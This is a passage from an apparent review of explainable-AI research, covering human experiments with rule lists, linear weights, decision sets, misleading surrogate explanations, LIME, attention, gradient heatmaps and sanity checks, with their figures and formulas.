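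Hiding the weights made no significant difference. On the wine task, people working from memory did better with weights (72.3 percent) than with rules (63.9 percent). On the mushroom task, people who could see the explanation did better with rules (78.7 percent) than with weights (65.6 percent). Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules suited the mushroom task because its tree had two fewer endpoints than the wine tree and its data contained more relationships that a weighted sum describes badly.

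These figures describe fairly capable readers, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension test. The explanations were also small, with trees two or three questions deep and linear models of three or six weights. Within that range, the larger versions were not significantly harder to use.

In a second session, people found it much harder to change one feature of a case so that the network's output would flip. On the wine task, they succeeded 43.6 percent of the time with weights and 26.8 percent with rules, while on the mushroom task the formats did not differ significantly. People who had learned rules made smaller changes, perhaps because they remembered a threshold and moved the value just past it. But the threshold came from the surrogate, and the network's output might flip at a different value. A loan officer who used a surrogate's rules to tell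 an applicant what to change could give bad advice for the same reason.

### Why rules are harder to remember than weights

Rawshan and colleagues first asked 24 students to think aloud while they worked, to find out how people reason with each format. The researchers identified seven strategies, three for predicting an output and four for changing it.

Some students who predicted from weights did rough arithmetic. They multiplied the largest weights by the feature values, ignored the small ones and estimated whether the total was above zero. The rest did no arithmetic and only remembered which way each feature moved the prediction. One student reasoned that high alcohol with low pH and little vinegar taint pointed to one type of wine. With a tree, students started at the top question, compared the case with the threshold and followed the branch to the next question.

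Some students tried to flip an output by working the arithmetic backwards, and others picked an influential feature and changed it until they felt the answer would be different. Students who had a decision tree moved a value across a threshold, usually at the first or last question. Some students repeated a change they had made earlier, whether or not it suited the new case.

It is easy to go wrong when following a decision tree from memory, because each step depends on the one before. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the right threshold was 0.72. Suppose a path has three questions, each with a feature and a threshold to remember. If the reader recalls each of these six items correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of recalling the whole path is $0.9^6$, or 53 percent. With a linear model, by contrast, someone who forgets one of six weights can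 still add up the other five, and the total will often fall on the right side of zero.

Rawshan and colleagues built a simulated user that includes a standard model of memory. Each remembered item $i$ has an activation

$$A_i = \ln\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \Delta t_{ij}^{-0.5}\Big) - m_i + \varepsilon$$

where $n_i$ is how often the person has used the item, $\Delta t_{ij}$ is the time since the $j$-th use, $m_i$ counts mismatches with what the person is trying to recall, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The simulated user recalls the item with the highest activation, provided it exceeds a threshold.

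If we ignore noise and mismatches and measure time in seconds, an item used once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of $\ln 0.1 = -2.3$. Four uses at about that time would raise it to $\ln 0.4 = -0.9$, and a single use four seconds ago gives $\ln 0.5 = -0.7$. Practice and recency can therefore substitute for each other to some extent.

Readers have to hold one item in memory for each weight, but several for each question in a tree: the feature, the threshold and which question comes next on each side. If a tree uses alcohol in two questions with different thresholds, the two are easy to confuse.

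The simulated user chooses among strategies by weighing the chance of being right against the time it takes:

$$V(s) = U(s) - \gamma\, T(s)$$

Here $U(s)$ is the chance that strategy $s$ succeeds, $T(s)$ is its expected time and $\gamma$ is how much the person minds spending time. After the researchers fitted the simulation to each participant, its accuracy in each condition of the prediction task was typically within about two percentage points of the participants' accuracy. They fitted and compared the simulation on the same people's answers, so this match is weaker support than it seems.

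In the simulation, the best strategy depended on the data. On the wine task, remembering the direction of each feature gave 73.3 percent accuracy, while rough arithmetic gave 48.1 percent, no better than guessing. On the mushroom task, rough arithmetic gave 62.7 percent and remembering directions gave 52.8 percent. The wine features had larger values, which made the sums harder to estimate.

A tutorial that teaches a model's patterns for later use depends on recall, so these results can guide its design. If the patterns are weights, a designer can test beforehand whether people do better with rough arithmetic or by remembering the weights' directions, then teach the better strategy. Rawshan and colleagues propose training people in effective strategies but did not test such a tutorial. If the patterns form a tree or a rule list, it is safer to leave it on the screen while people work. Participants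 in the hotel-review interviews asked for their guidelines to stay on the screen. The experiment took people about 51 minutes and did not test them again later, so the loss from hiding the rules might shrink with more practice or grow over several days.

### Tables, lists and unordered sets

Before 2026, studies comparing rules and weights had given conflicting results. Rawshan and colleagues cite work in which Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with a rule, helped people predict a model's output more precisely and with less effort. They also cite a broader study in which LIME, which explains a prediction with weights, helped people more than rules did. The data may account for part of the conflict, since the format that worked better on the wine data did worse on the mushroom data.

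Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). A decision table is a grid that shows the outcome for each combination of conditions. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* reports that their participants answered more accurately with tables on a credit-scoring task, and preferred them. A table lets the reader go straight to the relevant combination, but it grows quickly. Six yes-or-no conditions require 64 entries unless the designer can merge some.

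Rule lists avoid this growth by relying on order, so readers have to keep the earlier rules in mind. The rules in a decision set have no order, so people can read each one on its own.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues studied decision sets partly because of a 2016 experiment that compared them with rule lists. In that experiment, 47 students from a data mining course each received a decision set or a Bayesian rule list for diagnosing diseases. The students wrote two short descriptions of the patients whom the model would diagnose with a particular disease. They also answered ten true-or-false questions about whether certain symptoms were enough to be sure of a diagnosis.

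| | Decision set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time for a correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Correct true-or-false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Average time for a true-or-false answer | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

Students with the rule list often described a rule without saying that it applied only when none of the earlier rules did. Some mentioned other diseases instead, writing for example that a patient without lung cancer was likely to have depression.

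The gap was much wider for descriptions than for true-or-false questions. To describe everyone with depression, a reader of a rule list has to combine each depression rule with the exceptions above it. To find the output for one complete case, the reader only has to go down the list and stop at the first match. The experiment did not test that task. A decision set would probably be better for an auditor who wants to know how a model treats a whole group, but a list might work just as well for a clerk who looks up one case at a time.

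In a decision set, as in MUSE, two rules can match the same case and give different answers. A reader who does not know the tie-breaking rule then cannot be sure of the output.

### What slows readers down

Once a designer has chosen a format, it can still be complex in several ways, and penalising every kind of complexity would cost accuracy. Lage and colleagues wanted to know which kinds matter most to readers. They wrote decision sets by hand about the meals and medicines that suit various aliens, since nobody has prior beliefs about what an alien should eat. Then they varied three things:

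- the length of the set (two, five or ten lines, with two or five terms in each recommendation)
- the number of intermediate concepts (one, three or five)
- how often the features of the case appeared in the rules (two to five times)

An intermediate concept is a group of conditions that recurs across the rules. If several rules apply to an alien that is "coughing and feverish, or very tired", the designer can define this once as "unwell" and then use that name. The researchers named the concepts in half of the concept questions and spelled out the conditions each time in the other half.

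The participants predicted recommendations from the rules (forward simulation), checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and judged whether changing one feature would change that verdict. The researchers recruited 900 people and analyzed the responses of the 367 who passed the practice questions.

Intermediate concepts slowed people most. According to the fuller account in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, each additional concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer. Each additional line added about one second, and each additional term in the recommendation added about two. These effects of length were statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Repeating a feature added a few seconds at most, which was not significant in either setting.

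Naming the concepts slowed people by about eight seconds on questions about meals and 13 seconds on questions about medicines. The researchers had expected names to help, because they shorten the rules. They suggest that separate definitions may have made the text harder to scan, and that highlighting the relevant terms might fix this. The questions also required people to use every concept, so each added concept meant more reasoning as well as more text. The result doesn't show that a familiar name, such as "diabetic", slows readers as much as a new one.

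None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so the harder tasks mostly took them longer. A reviewer with a quota could not always take that extra time, and might make more mistakes instead.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) found that people were less accurate when a model took more operations to run on one input. An operation is a step such as multiplying two numbers or comparing a value with a threshold. Accuracy among the 1,000 participants fell both when they ran the model themselves and when they predicted how a small change to the input would affect its output. Designers can use the number of operations to compare different kinds of model quickly, but it gives multiplying two decimals the same weight as checking whether someone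 is over 60.

Questions about changes were also the hardest in the alien experiments. In the experiment on length, they took about 14 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation, and people got more of them wrong. Auditors ask this kind of question when they check whether a model's answer would differ for someone of another race or gender.

Designers can also account for the reader's effort when they train an explanation. *Rules or Weights?* cites the example of COGAM, a 2020 method by Abdul and colleagues for measuring and moderating cognitive load. A penalty on load works like the penalty per rule in CORELS, except that the designer tries to penalize whatever burdens the reader, not just length. The alien experiments suggest that this penalty should be larger for an unfamiliar concept than for an extra line.

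### Rules that people can apply but do not believe

People can apply a rule correctly and still not find it convincing. For example, a model that gives every case the most common answer is extremely easy to apply, but few people would accept it as an explanation. Fürnkranz and colleagues define a model's plausibility as how likely a user is to accept it as an explanation for a prediction. They argue that longer rules can be more plausible, which would explain why participants in their study preferred longer rules in two of four subject areas.

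They connect this with known errors of judgement. In the conjunction fallacy, people rate a combination of two things as more probable than one of them alone, although it cannot be. Similarly, an extra condition can make a rule seem better informed even if it doesn't make the rule more accurate. People also give too little weight to sample size. A rule that was right for nine out of ten patients has the same success rate as one that was right for 900 out of 1,000, but the first result could easily be due to luck.

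Designers may therefore have to choose between rules that are quick to apply and rules that people will accept. A hospital might reasonably add a familiar symptom to a correct rule if doctors would otherwise ignore the rule. But the same addition could harm a review of the model, because reviewers scrutinize a plausible rule less.

### Noticing a mistake in a visible formula

In the apartment experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people corrected the model's worst prices less when they could see its formula, even though readable models are supposed to let people catch errors. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, plus a constant. One test apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. Anyone who saw the formula could have worked out that the second and third bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price.

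In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the model's formula corrected its mistakes less well than the others did. The same happened in the second, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth to resemble the rest of the United States. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all twelve apartments before they learned that there was a model, and those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes as well as the others did.

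Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. One is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people had to predict the model's price before giving their own. Those who saw the simple formula predicted the model's price well, so they started from a figure that was far too high. People with a black box assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and started from a better figure. The other explanation is that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment.

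The fourth experiment, with 800 people, distinguished between the two explanations by dropping the step in which people predicted the model's price. People who saw the formula still corrected the model's mistakes less, so anchoring on their own predictions cannot be the whole explanation. In the same experiment, the note about the odd layout nearly removed the difference, which supports the second explanation.

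Showing people more of the model did not help them. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting the model's output and made the least accurate price estimates overall. On typical apartments, people estimated prices more accurately with a model than without one. But on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model came closest to the sale price.

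These results come from people who were busy pricing apartments. Someone who reads a formula to find its faults may do much better. The researchers, for example, knew which apartments the model would misprice because they had looked at the weight it gave to bathrooms. An engineer could do the same before anyone uses the model, and then write a warning for the cases it handles badly.

The experiments support having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's, and having software flag unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding the formula until the user asks for it, but they did not test this. All four experiments used a formula for prices, so they don't show whether a rule list would distract people as much. A rule list may give people less to read at once, since they can stop at the first rule that matches.

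### Summaries that leave out the fault

In the apartment experiments, people missed a fault that was on the screen. A surrogate can be worse because it may not show the fault at all. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, deliberately built surrogates that left faults out and tested whether they would gain people's trust.

In one study, 47 law students who had at least some familiarity with bail decisions first looked at 37 facts about defendants and marked which ones a model should and should not use. They agreed unanimously that it should not use race or gender. They most wanted it to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

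The researchers then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. One of its rules labelled an African American defendant as risky if he was male and did not pay rent. The model was 83.3 percent accurate on held-out cases. Because it was a set of readable rules, the researchers could show it directly to some students and see whether they objected.

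They also produced three surrogates with a modified version of MUSE, the method that sorts cases into groups and describes the model's behaviour in each. They kept a feature out of a surrogate by deleting every candidate condition that mentioned it, and brought in a feature the original model did not use by rewarding the algorithm for using it. They then showed each of 41 students either the model or one of the surrogates and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

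| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

The three surrogates had almost the same fidelity, so fidelity cannot explain the difference in trust. The reasons students gave were also mainly about whether race and gender appeared in the rules. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. With only about ten students per row, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the top two rows and the bottom two is very large.

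A surrogate can match a model that uses race without using race itself, because other features correlate with race, as in Rudin's rearrest data. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even with perfect fidelity. Suppose two features always have the same value, but one is acceptable and the other is forbidden. If the model uses the forbidden feature and the surrogate applies the same rule to the acceptable one, their outputs match on every case, and a reader of the surrogate will never see the forbidden feature.

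They also give a condition under which a misleading surrogate must exist for a model that readers would reject. It assumes that readers trust a model if its summary contains the features they want, omits the ones they object to and disagrees with the model on no more than a share $\epsilon_+$ of cases. The condition is

$$L + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A \le \epsilon_+$$

Here $L$ is how often the best unrestricted surrogate disagrees with the model, and $\epsilon_R$ is how often the closest model with acceptable features disagrees with the original. The term $\epsilon_A$ is the fidelity lost when a summary of that closest model may also use only acceptable features. If these are 1, 2 and 1 percent, the left side comes to 6 percent, so anyone satisfied with 94 percent fidelity could be misled. The better the other features predict race, the smaller $\epsilon_R$ becomes, and the easier it is to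 hide that a model uses race.

The experiment also gives some support to readable models, since only about one student in eleven trusted the biased model after reading its actual rules. Unlike the apartment pricers, the students were judging the model rather than a case, and the problem was a word they were already looking for. They would probably have found it harder to spot a fault that nobody had thought to forbid.

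Lakkaraju and Bastani tried one remedy with the six remaining students, who could use MUSE to see different views of the model, including how it treated defendants of each race. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish how well the remedy works, and it requires software that gives accurate answers. A company that wanted to hide the bias could refuse to show results by race.

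Asking people how changing an input would affect the output does not solve the problem if they answer from the surrogate. A careful reader of the most trusted surrogate would wrongly conclude that changing a defendant's race never changes the model's output, because this is true only of the surrogate. An auditor who can run the model can check this by changing only the race in a defendant's record and seeing whether the prediction changes.

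## Heatmaps and highlighted words

Short rule lists rarely suit models that work on images or text, so researchers usually explain these models one prediction at a time. They calculate the feature importance of each word or pixel, which measures how much it changed the model's output, and show these numbers as colours. The result is highlighted words or, for images, a heatmap, which many papers call a saliency map.

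In a linear model, such as the word-weight model for hotel reviews, the importance of feature $i$ in one case is $w_i x_i$, its weight times its value. Most other models have no single weight for each word, and the effect of one word can depend on the others. Researchers then have to estimate importance, and different methods can give different answers for the same prediction.

### LIME on a five-word review

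*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which works on any classifier. LIME makes altered copies of an input, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a small linear model to the outputs as a local surrogate for the classifier.

Suppose a black box gives the review "My husband loved the bathroom" a 0.70 probability of being fake. LIME deletes words at random and records what the model outputs for the remaining text. The numbers here are made up:

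| Text given to the model | Probability of fake | Weight in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| My husband loved the bathroom | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| husband loved the bathroom | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| My husband the bathroom | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| My husband loved bathroom | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| My loved the bathroom | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| My husband loved the | 0.90 | 0.8 |
| My loved the | 0.50 | 0.4 |

The last column lists the weights, which give texts closer to the original more influence. LIME calculates each weight as $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance between the altered text $z$ and the original, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

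The designer also limits how many words the explanation may use. With a limit of two, LIME picks "husband" and "bathroom", because deleting any of the other words changes nothing. It then looks for the linear model $g$ that comes closest to the black box $f$ by minimising

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2$$

For the seven texts in the table, the best fit is

$$g = 0.45 + 0.47\,[\text{husband}] - 0.23\,[\text{bathroom}]$$

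where each bracket is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. So "husband" counts towards fake and "bathroom" counts, about half as strongly, towards genuine. For the full review, the formula gives 0.69, almost the same as the black box. For "My loved the", which had the lowest weight, it gives 0.45 instead of 0.50. The black box in this example also treats "husband" as slightly stronger evidence when "bathroom" is present (it adds 0.50) than when it is absent (0.40). LIME merges these into a single figure of 0.47.

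Five words allow only 32 combinations, but a real review has too many to try, so LIME takes a random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 altered texts per explanation in some of their experiments. Two runs with different samples can highlight different words, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to ignore this kind of uncertainty. For photographs, LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and greys some of them out.

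Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the right words by applying it to simple models that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of them. It does less well when the explanation cannot represent what the model is doing. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out patches will not show that the label depends on the colour of the whole picture.

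### Attention weights and gradients

LIME needs only a model's outputs. Other methods use its internal calculations. Many neural networks, including large language models, contain attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input. An attention layer gives each part a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

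The network then adds together the information $v_i$ from each part, weighted by $\alpha_i$, to get $\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$. It calculates these weights anyway, so designers can colour the input by $\alpha_i$ with almost no extra computation. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), researchers took an 8-by-8 grid of attention weights from a model that sorts chest X-rays by severity and enlarged it to cover the image. They preferred attention to heatmaps based on gradients, which they considered unstable and unrepresentative of how the model reaches its decision.

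A large attention weight $\alpha_i$ means that much of $v_i$ enters the mixture, but later layers may ignore it or use it as evidence for either answer. The heatmap also depends on how the weights are combined across layers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found that most methods marked the malignant lesion on a breast MRI scan, while attention rollout, a common way of combining attention weights, spread the colour more widely.

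Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. If $S(x)$ is a model's score for "cat", the gradient $\partial S/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score changes when pixel $i$ changes slightly. For a linear model, this is the pixel's weight.

The gradient can miss a pixel that matters. Suppose the score rises by one point as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At a brightness of 2, a slight change has no effect, so the gradient is zero, even though the pixel has added a full point. Integrated gradients solves this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank baseline $\bar{x}$ to the actual input:

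$$(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the total change of 2 gives the correct contribution of one point. Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image. Grad-CAM, which is common in medical imaging, uses gradients at a late layer where the network has reduced the picture to a coarse grid, so it marks blurry regions instead of single pixels.

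### Signed and unsigned highlights

A designer can colour "husband" red for fake and "bathroom" green for genuine. These are signed highlights, because the colour shows which answer each word supports. Unsigned highlights use one colour and show only that a word mattered. In an unsigned version, "husband" would be dark blue and "bathroom" light blue, and a reader might easily take both as signs of a fake.

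In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and a headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. If all three are highlighted in one colour, the doctor can't see that one of them counts against the prediction.

Attention weights are never negative, so highlights based on them are always unsigned. Designers who use gradients can choose whether to show the sign. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the two usual displays, one that drops the minus signs and one that uses separate colours for positive and negative importance.

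If most of the dark words in a review are red, the reader can guess that the model's answer is "fake". A designer who wants people to reach their own decision may therefore prefer to leave out the signs.

### What readers gain from highlighted words

In their 2019 experiment, Lai and Tan assigned 80 online workers to each kind of help. Each worker judged 20 hotel reviews after seeing three worked examples. The highlights marked the ten words with the largest weights in a linear model, with darker blue for larger weights, but did not show whether a weight was positive or negative.

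| Help shown with each review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| Two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | No significant gain |
| Highlighted words | Slightly higher than with no help |
| Model's answer | 61.9% |
| Model's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Model's answer and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Model's answer and a statement that it is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights alone helped a little, possibly only because of the worked examples. One of these examples was a fake review with "my" highlighted many times, and a participant reported looking for the same pattern afterwards. Lai and Tan suggested using tutorials to explain the highlights, and later work tested highlights after a tutorial.

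Highlights made a bigger difference when people could also see the model's answer, but mostly because people followed the model more. They agreed with it on 78.7 percent of reviews. Someone who followed an 87 percent accurate model on a random 78.7 percent of reviews, and chose the opposite answer on the rest, would be right 71.2 percent of the time. The participants scored 72.5 percent, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing when to follow it. When random words were highlighted, people agreed with the model on 73.4 percent of reviews, which was still more than when they saw its answer alone. The real highlights did significantly better than random ones, so people were not just responding to the colour.

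Newer experiments use language models to write explanations. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. About half were trained tutors, and the rest came from an online panel. In each condition, GPT-4 supplied answers for 20 cases, 16 of them correct. In some conditions it also supplied a written reason, highlights within the tutor's message, or both.

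Written reasons significantly increased over-reliance, the share of GPT-4's wrong answers that people accepted, but highlights did not. Among the trained tutors, over-reliance was 66.0 percent with only the answer, 65.4 percent with highlights and 75.0 percent with written reasons. Written reasons also reduced under-reliance, so people rejected fewer correct answers. These effects roughly cancelled out, and neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. People took roughly 10 to 13 seconds per case with either kind of explanation, compared with six or seven with the answer alone.

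The over-reliance figures overstate how much the AI misled people, because people gave the same wrong answers in just over half of these cases when they saw no AI answer. The highlights also differed from those in the hotel-review study. GPT-4 marked phrases as effective praise, and nobody calculated how much each phrase had affected its answer. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to marked text, but it is weak evidence about feature importance.

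### What viewers gain from heatmaps

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested whether people notice when a heatmap is bad. They asked 1,058 people to guess someone's age from a photograph. Some participants also saw a model's guess, and some of these also saw a heatmap. The guess always came from the same good model, but the heatmap could come from that model, from a faulty model that used the background, or from a random process that ignored the face.

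| What people saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and the model's own heatmap | 8.0 |
| Guess and the faulty model's heatmap | 8.5 |
| Guess and a random heatmap | 8.7 |

The model's age guesses helped, but none of the differences between the heatmaps were statistically significant. People did not trust the guesses significantly less when the heatmap marked the wall behind the person. They rated the model's own heatmaps 5.37 and the random ones 4.71 on a seven-point scale of how reasonable the explanations seemed. Some participants noticed that the colours were in the wrong place but relied on the guesses anyway because the ages seemed about right. That was sensible because the guesses were good, but in practice a strange heatmap may be the only warning that a model is faulty.

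*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 small studies with 950 people in total. In one study, people saw a photograph of a bird, the species a model had predicted (with its name hidden) and a Grad-CAM heatmap. They believed 72.4 percent of the correct predictions, but also 67.2 percent of the wrong ones.

In another study, people saw heatmaps for four possible species and picked the one they thought was correct. They chose correctly 71.2 percent of the time when the model had been right, but only 26.4 percent of the time when it had been wrong, which is about the same as guessing. The heatmap for a correct answer apparently looks more convincing, but people who choose by heatmap will mostly repeat the model's mistakes.

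Kim and colleagues also tested BagNet, an image model that adds up the values in a heatmap for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. BagNet's heatmap is the model's actual calculation, so there is no fidelity gap. People still identified the model's prediction only about half the time when it was correct and 30 percent of the time when it was wrong. The four heatmaps probably looked too similar for people to compare their totals by eye.

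The networks in these studies are now old, but later work has found similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to infer the missing panel in visual puzzles. People working alone solved 24.6 percent. The groups that saw an AI answer solved between 53.5 and 60.5 percent, and adding a heatmap or a written explanation made no significant difference. With only 20 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

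In an earlier experiment with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues showed the AI's answer first and then a heatmap or written explanation. The explanations made people more confident but no more accurate. But on logic questions from a law school admission test, written explanations raised accuracy from 48.5 to 72.5 percent, above the AI's 60 percent. Readers can check the steps of a written argument against the question, while a heatmap only marks parts of the puzzle.

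Doctors might use heatmaps better than online workers do, since they know what a tumour looks like. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of explanations with clinicians, most of which tested heatmaps or similar displays. Clinicians often liked them. In one of the more reliable studies, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed 82.5 percent of brain scans correctly on their own, 87.7 percent with an AI answer and 88.5 percent with a heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In an emergency department, 45 physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. Two studies found improvements, but they had only nine and four participants.

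A heatmap can also lead experts to reject a correct answer. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant lesion that eight doctors had first judged benign. The model called it malignant, but seven of the eight thought its heatmap marked the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis. This was one of four cases the researchers chose for being controversial, so it does not show how often this happens.

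### Using heatmaps to find faults

Heatmaps may be more useful to people who review a model than to people who decide cases with it. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated this by deliberately training a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom.

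The researchers showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations.

| | Before LIME | After LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
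| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow just by looking again. But the change is large, and snow is easy to recognise once it is marked.

A second demonstration used a text classifier to sort newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism, with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers and appeared almost entirely in the atheism group. On ordinary web pages about religion, its accuracy was only 57.3 percent. A version trained on cleaned messages did worse on the original test (88.6 percent) but better on the web pages (69.0 percent). People with no machine learning background could generally pick the better classifier from the highlighted words, although the original test scores favoured the other one.

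People could also repair the bad classifier by marking words for deletion. In three rounds of less than four minutes each, they removed about 200 words, and the classifier became much more accurate on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the repair worked better when they used LIME's weights to choose which messages people saw.

### Heatmaps of random networks

A heatmap can help find faults in this way only if it depends on the model. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps do in 2018 by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first. This erases everything the network has learned, so a heatmap that explains the network should change completely.

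Plain gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on their way back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmap throughout. So did guided backpropagation combined with Grad-CAM. Both methods' heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. An engineer could see a neat outline of a bird in such a heatmap and conclude that the network had learned to recognise birds.

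For integrated gradients, the bird was still visible in an unsigned heatmap after the researchers had randomised several layers. But the pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Designers who drop the signs can therefore hide the part of the heatmap that depends most on what the network learned.

In another test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the training images but could only guess the labels of new ones. Guided backpropagation still plausibly marked the strokes of a handwritten zero.

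Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, defend the methods that failed. When a picture contains only a handwritten digit on a blank background, a good heatmap of a trained network should mark the digit. A heatmap of a random network may mark it too, because there is nothing else to mark. The two heatmaps are then similar because of the picture, not because of a flaw in the method.

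They tested this with pictures that contained two objects, such as a cup of espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to identify only the object from a particular group. With guided backpropagation, the trained network's heatmap marked the espresso, while the heatmaps of networks without this training marked both objects. The method can depend on the model, then, at least in some tasks. But Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that passing such a test may prove very little. The original results remain a problem for anyone who uses these heatmaps on pictures of a single centred object, where the heatmaps of trained and untrained networks can look alike.

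### Cues that nobody suspects

The students who found the snow had seen a heatmap of a picture that contained snow, but an engineer who reviews a medical model may not know which pictures contain the misleading cue or what it looks like. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this situation by planting cues in training images. In one dataset of hand X-rays, they added a hospital tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty, so that a model could use the tag instead of the bones. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

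When an X-ray contained the tag, heatmaps of the faulty models usually marked it, but heatmaps of models that ignored the tag often did too. The researchers scored each heatmap by its similarity to an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. In a task with dog breeds, plain gradients scored 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that did not. On the hand X-rays, the scores were 0.65 and 0.56, a difference in the expected direction. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur, which has no outline.

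The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who were not warned about possible cues, those who saw heatmaps gave the faulty model a median score of 3, and those who saw only its predictions gave it a 4. The heatmaps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. A warning did not lower the score further. Only the group that received a warning and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, rejected the faulty model, with a median score of 2.

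*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Adebayo and colleagues consider heatmaps useful when the cue is visible and the reviewer already suspects it. The reviewer should choose images that contain the suspected cue and produce heatmaps for the class it might indicate. Because of the false alarms, a tag marked by the heatmap would not prove that the model relies on it.

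### Where, but not why

A heatmap shows locations, but a model can use the same location for several reasons. If the colour covers a dog's head, the model may be using the shape of the ears, the colour of the fur or the sharpness of the photograph. Snow was easy to interpret because it occupied a separate part of the picture. The same problem affects text, where a highlight on "Chicago" does not explain why the city's name should suggest a fake review.

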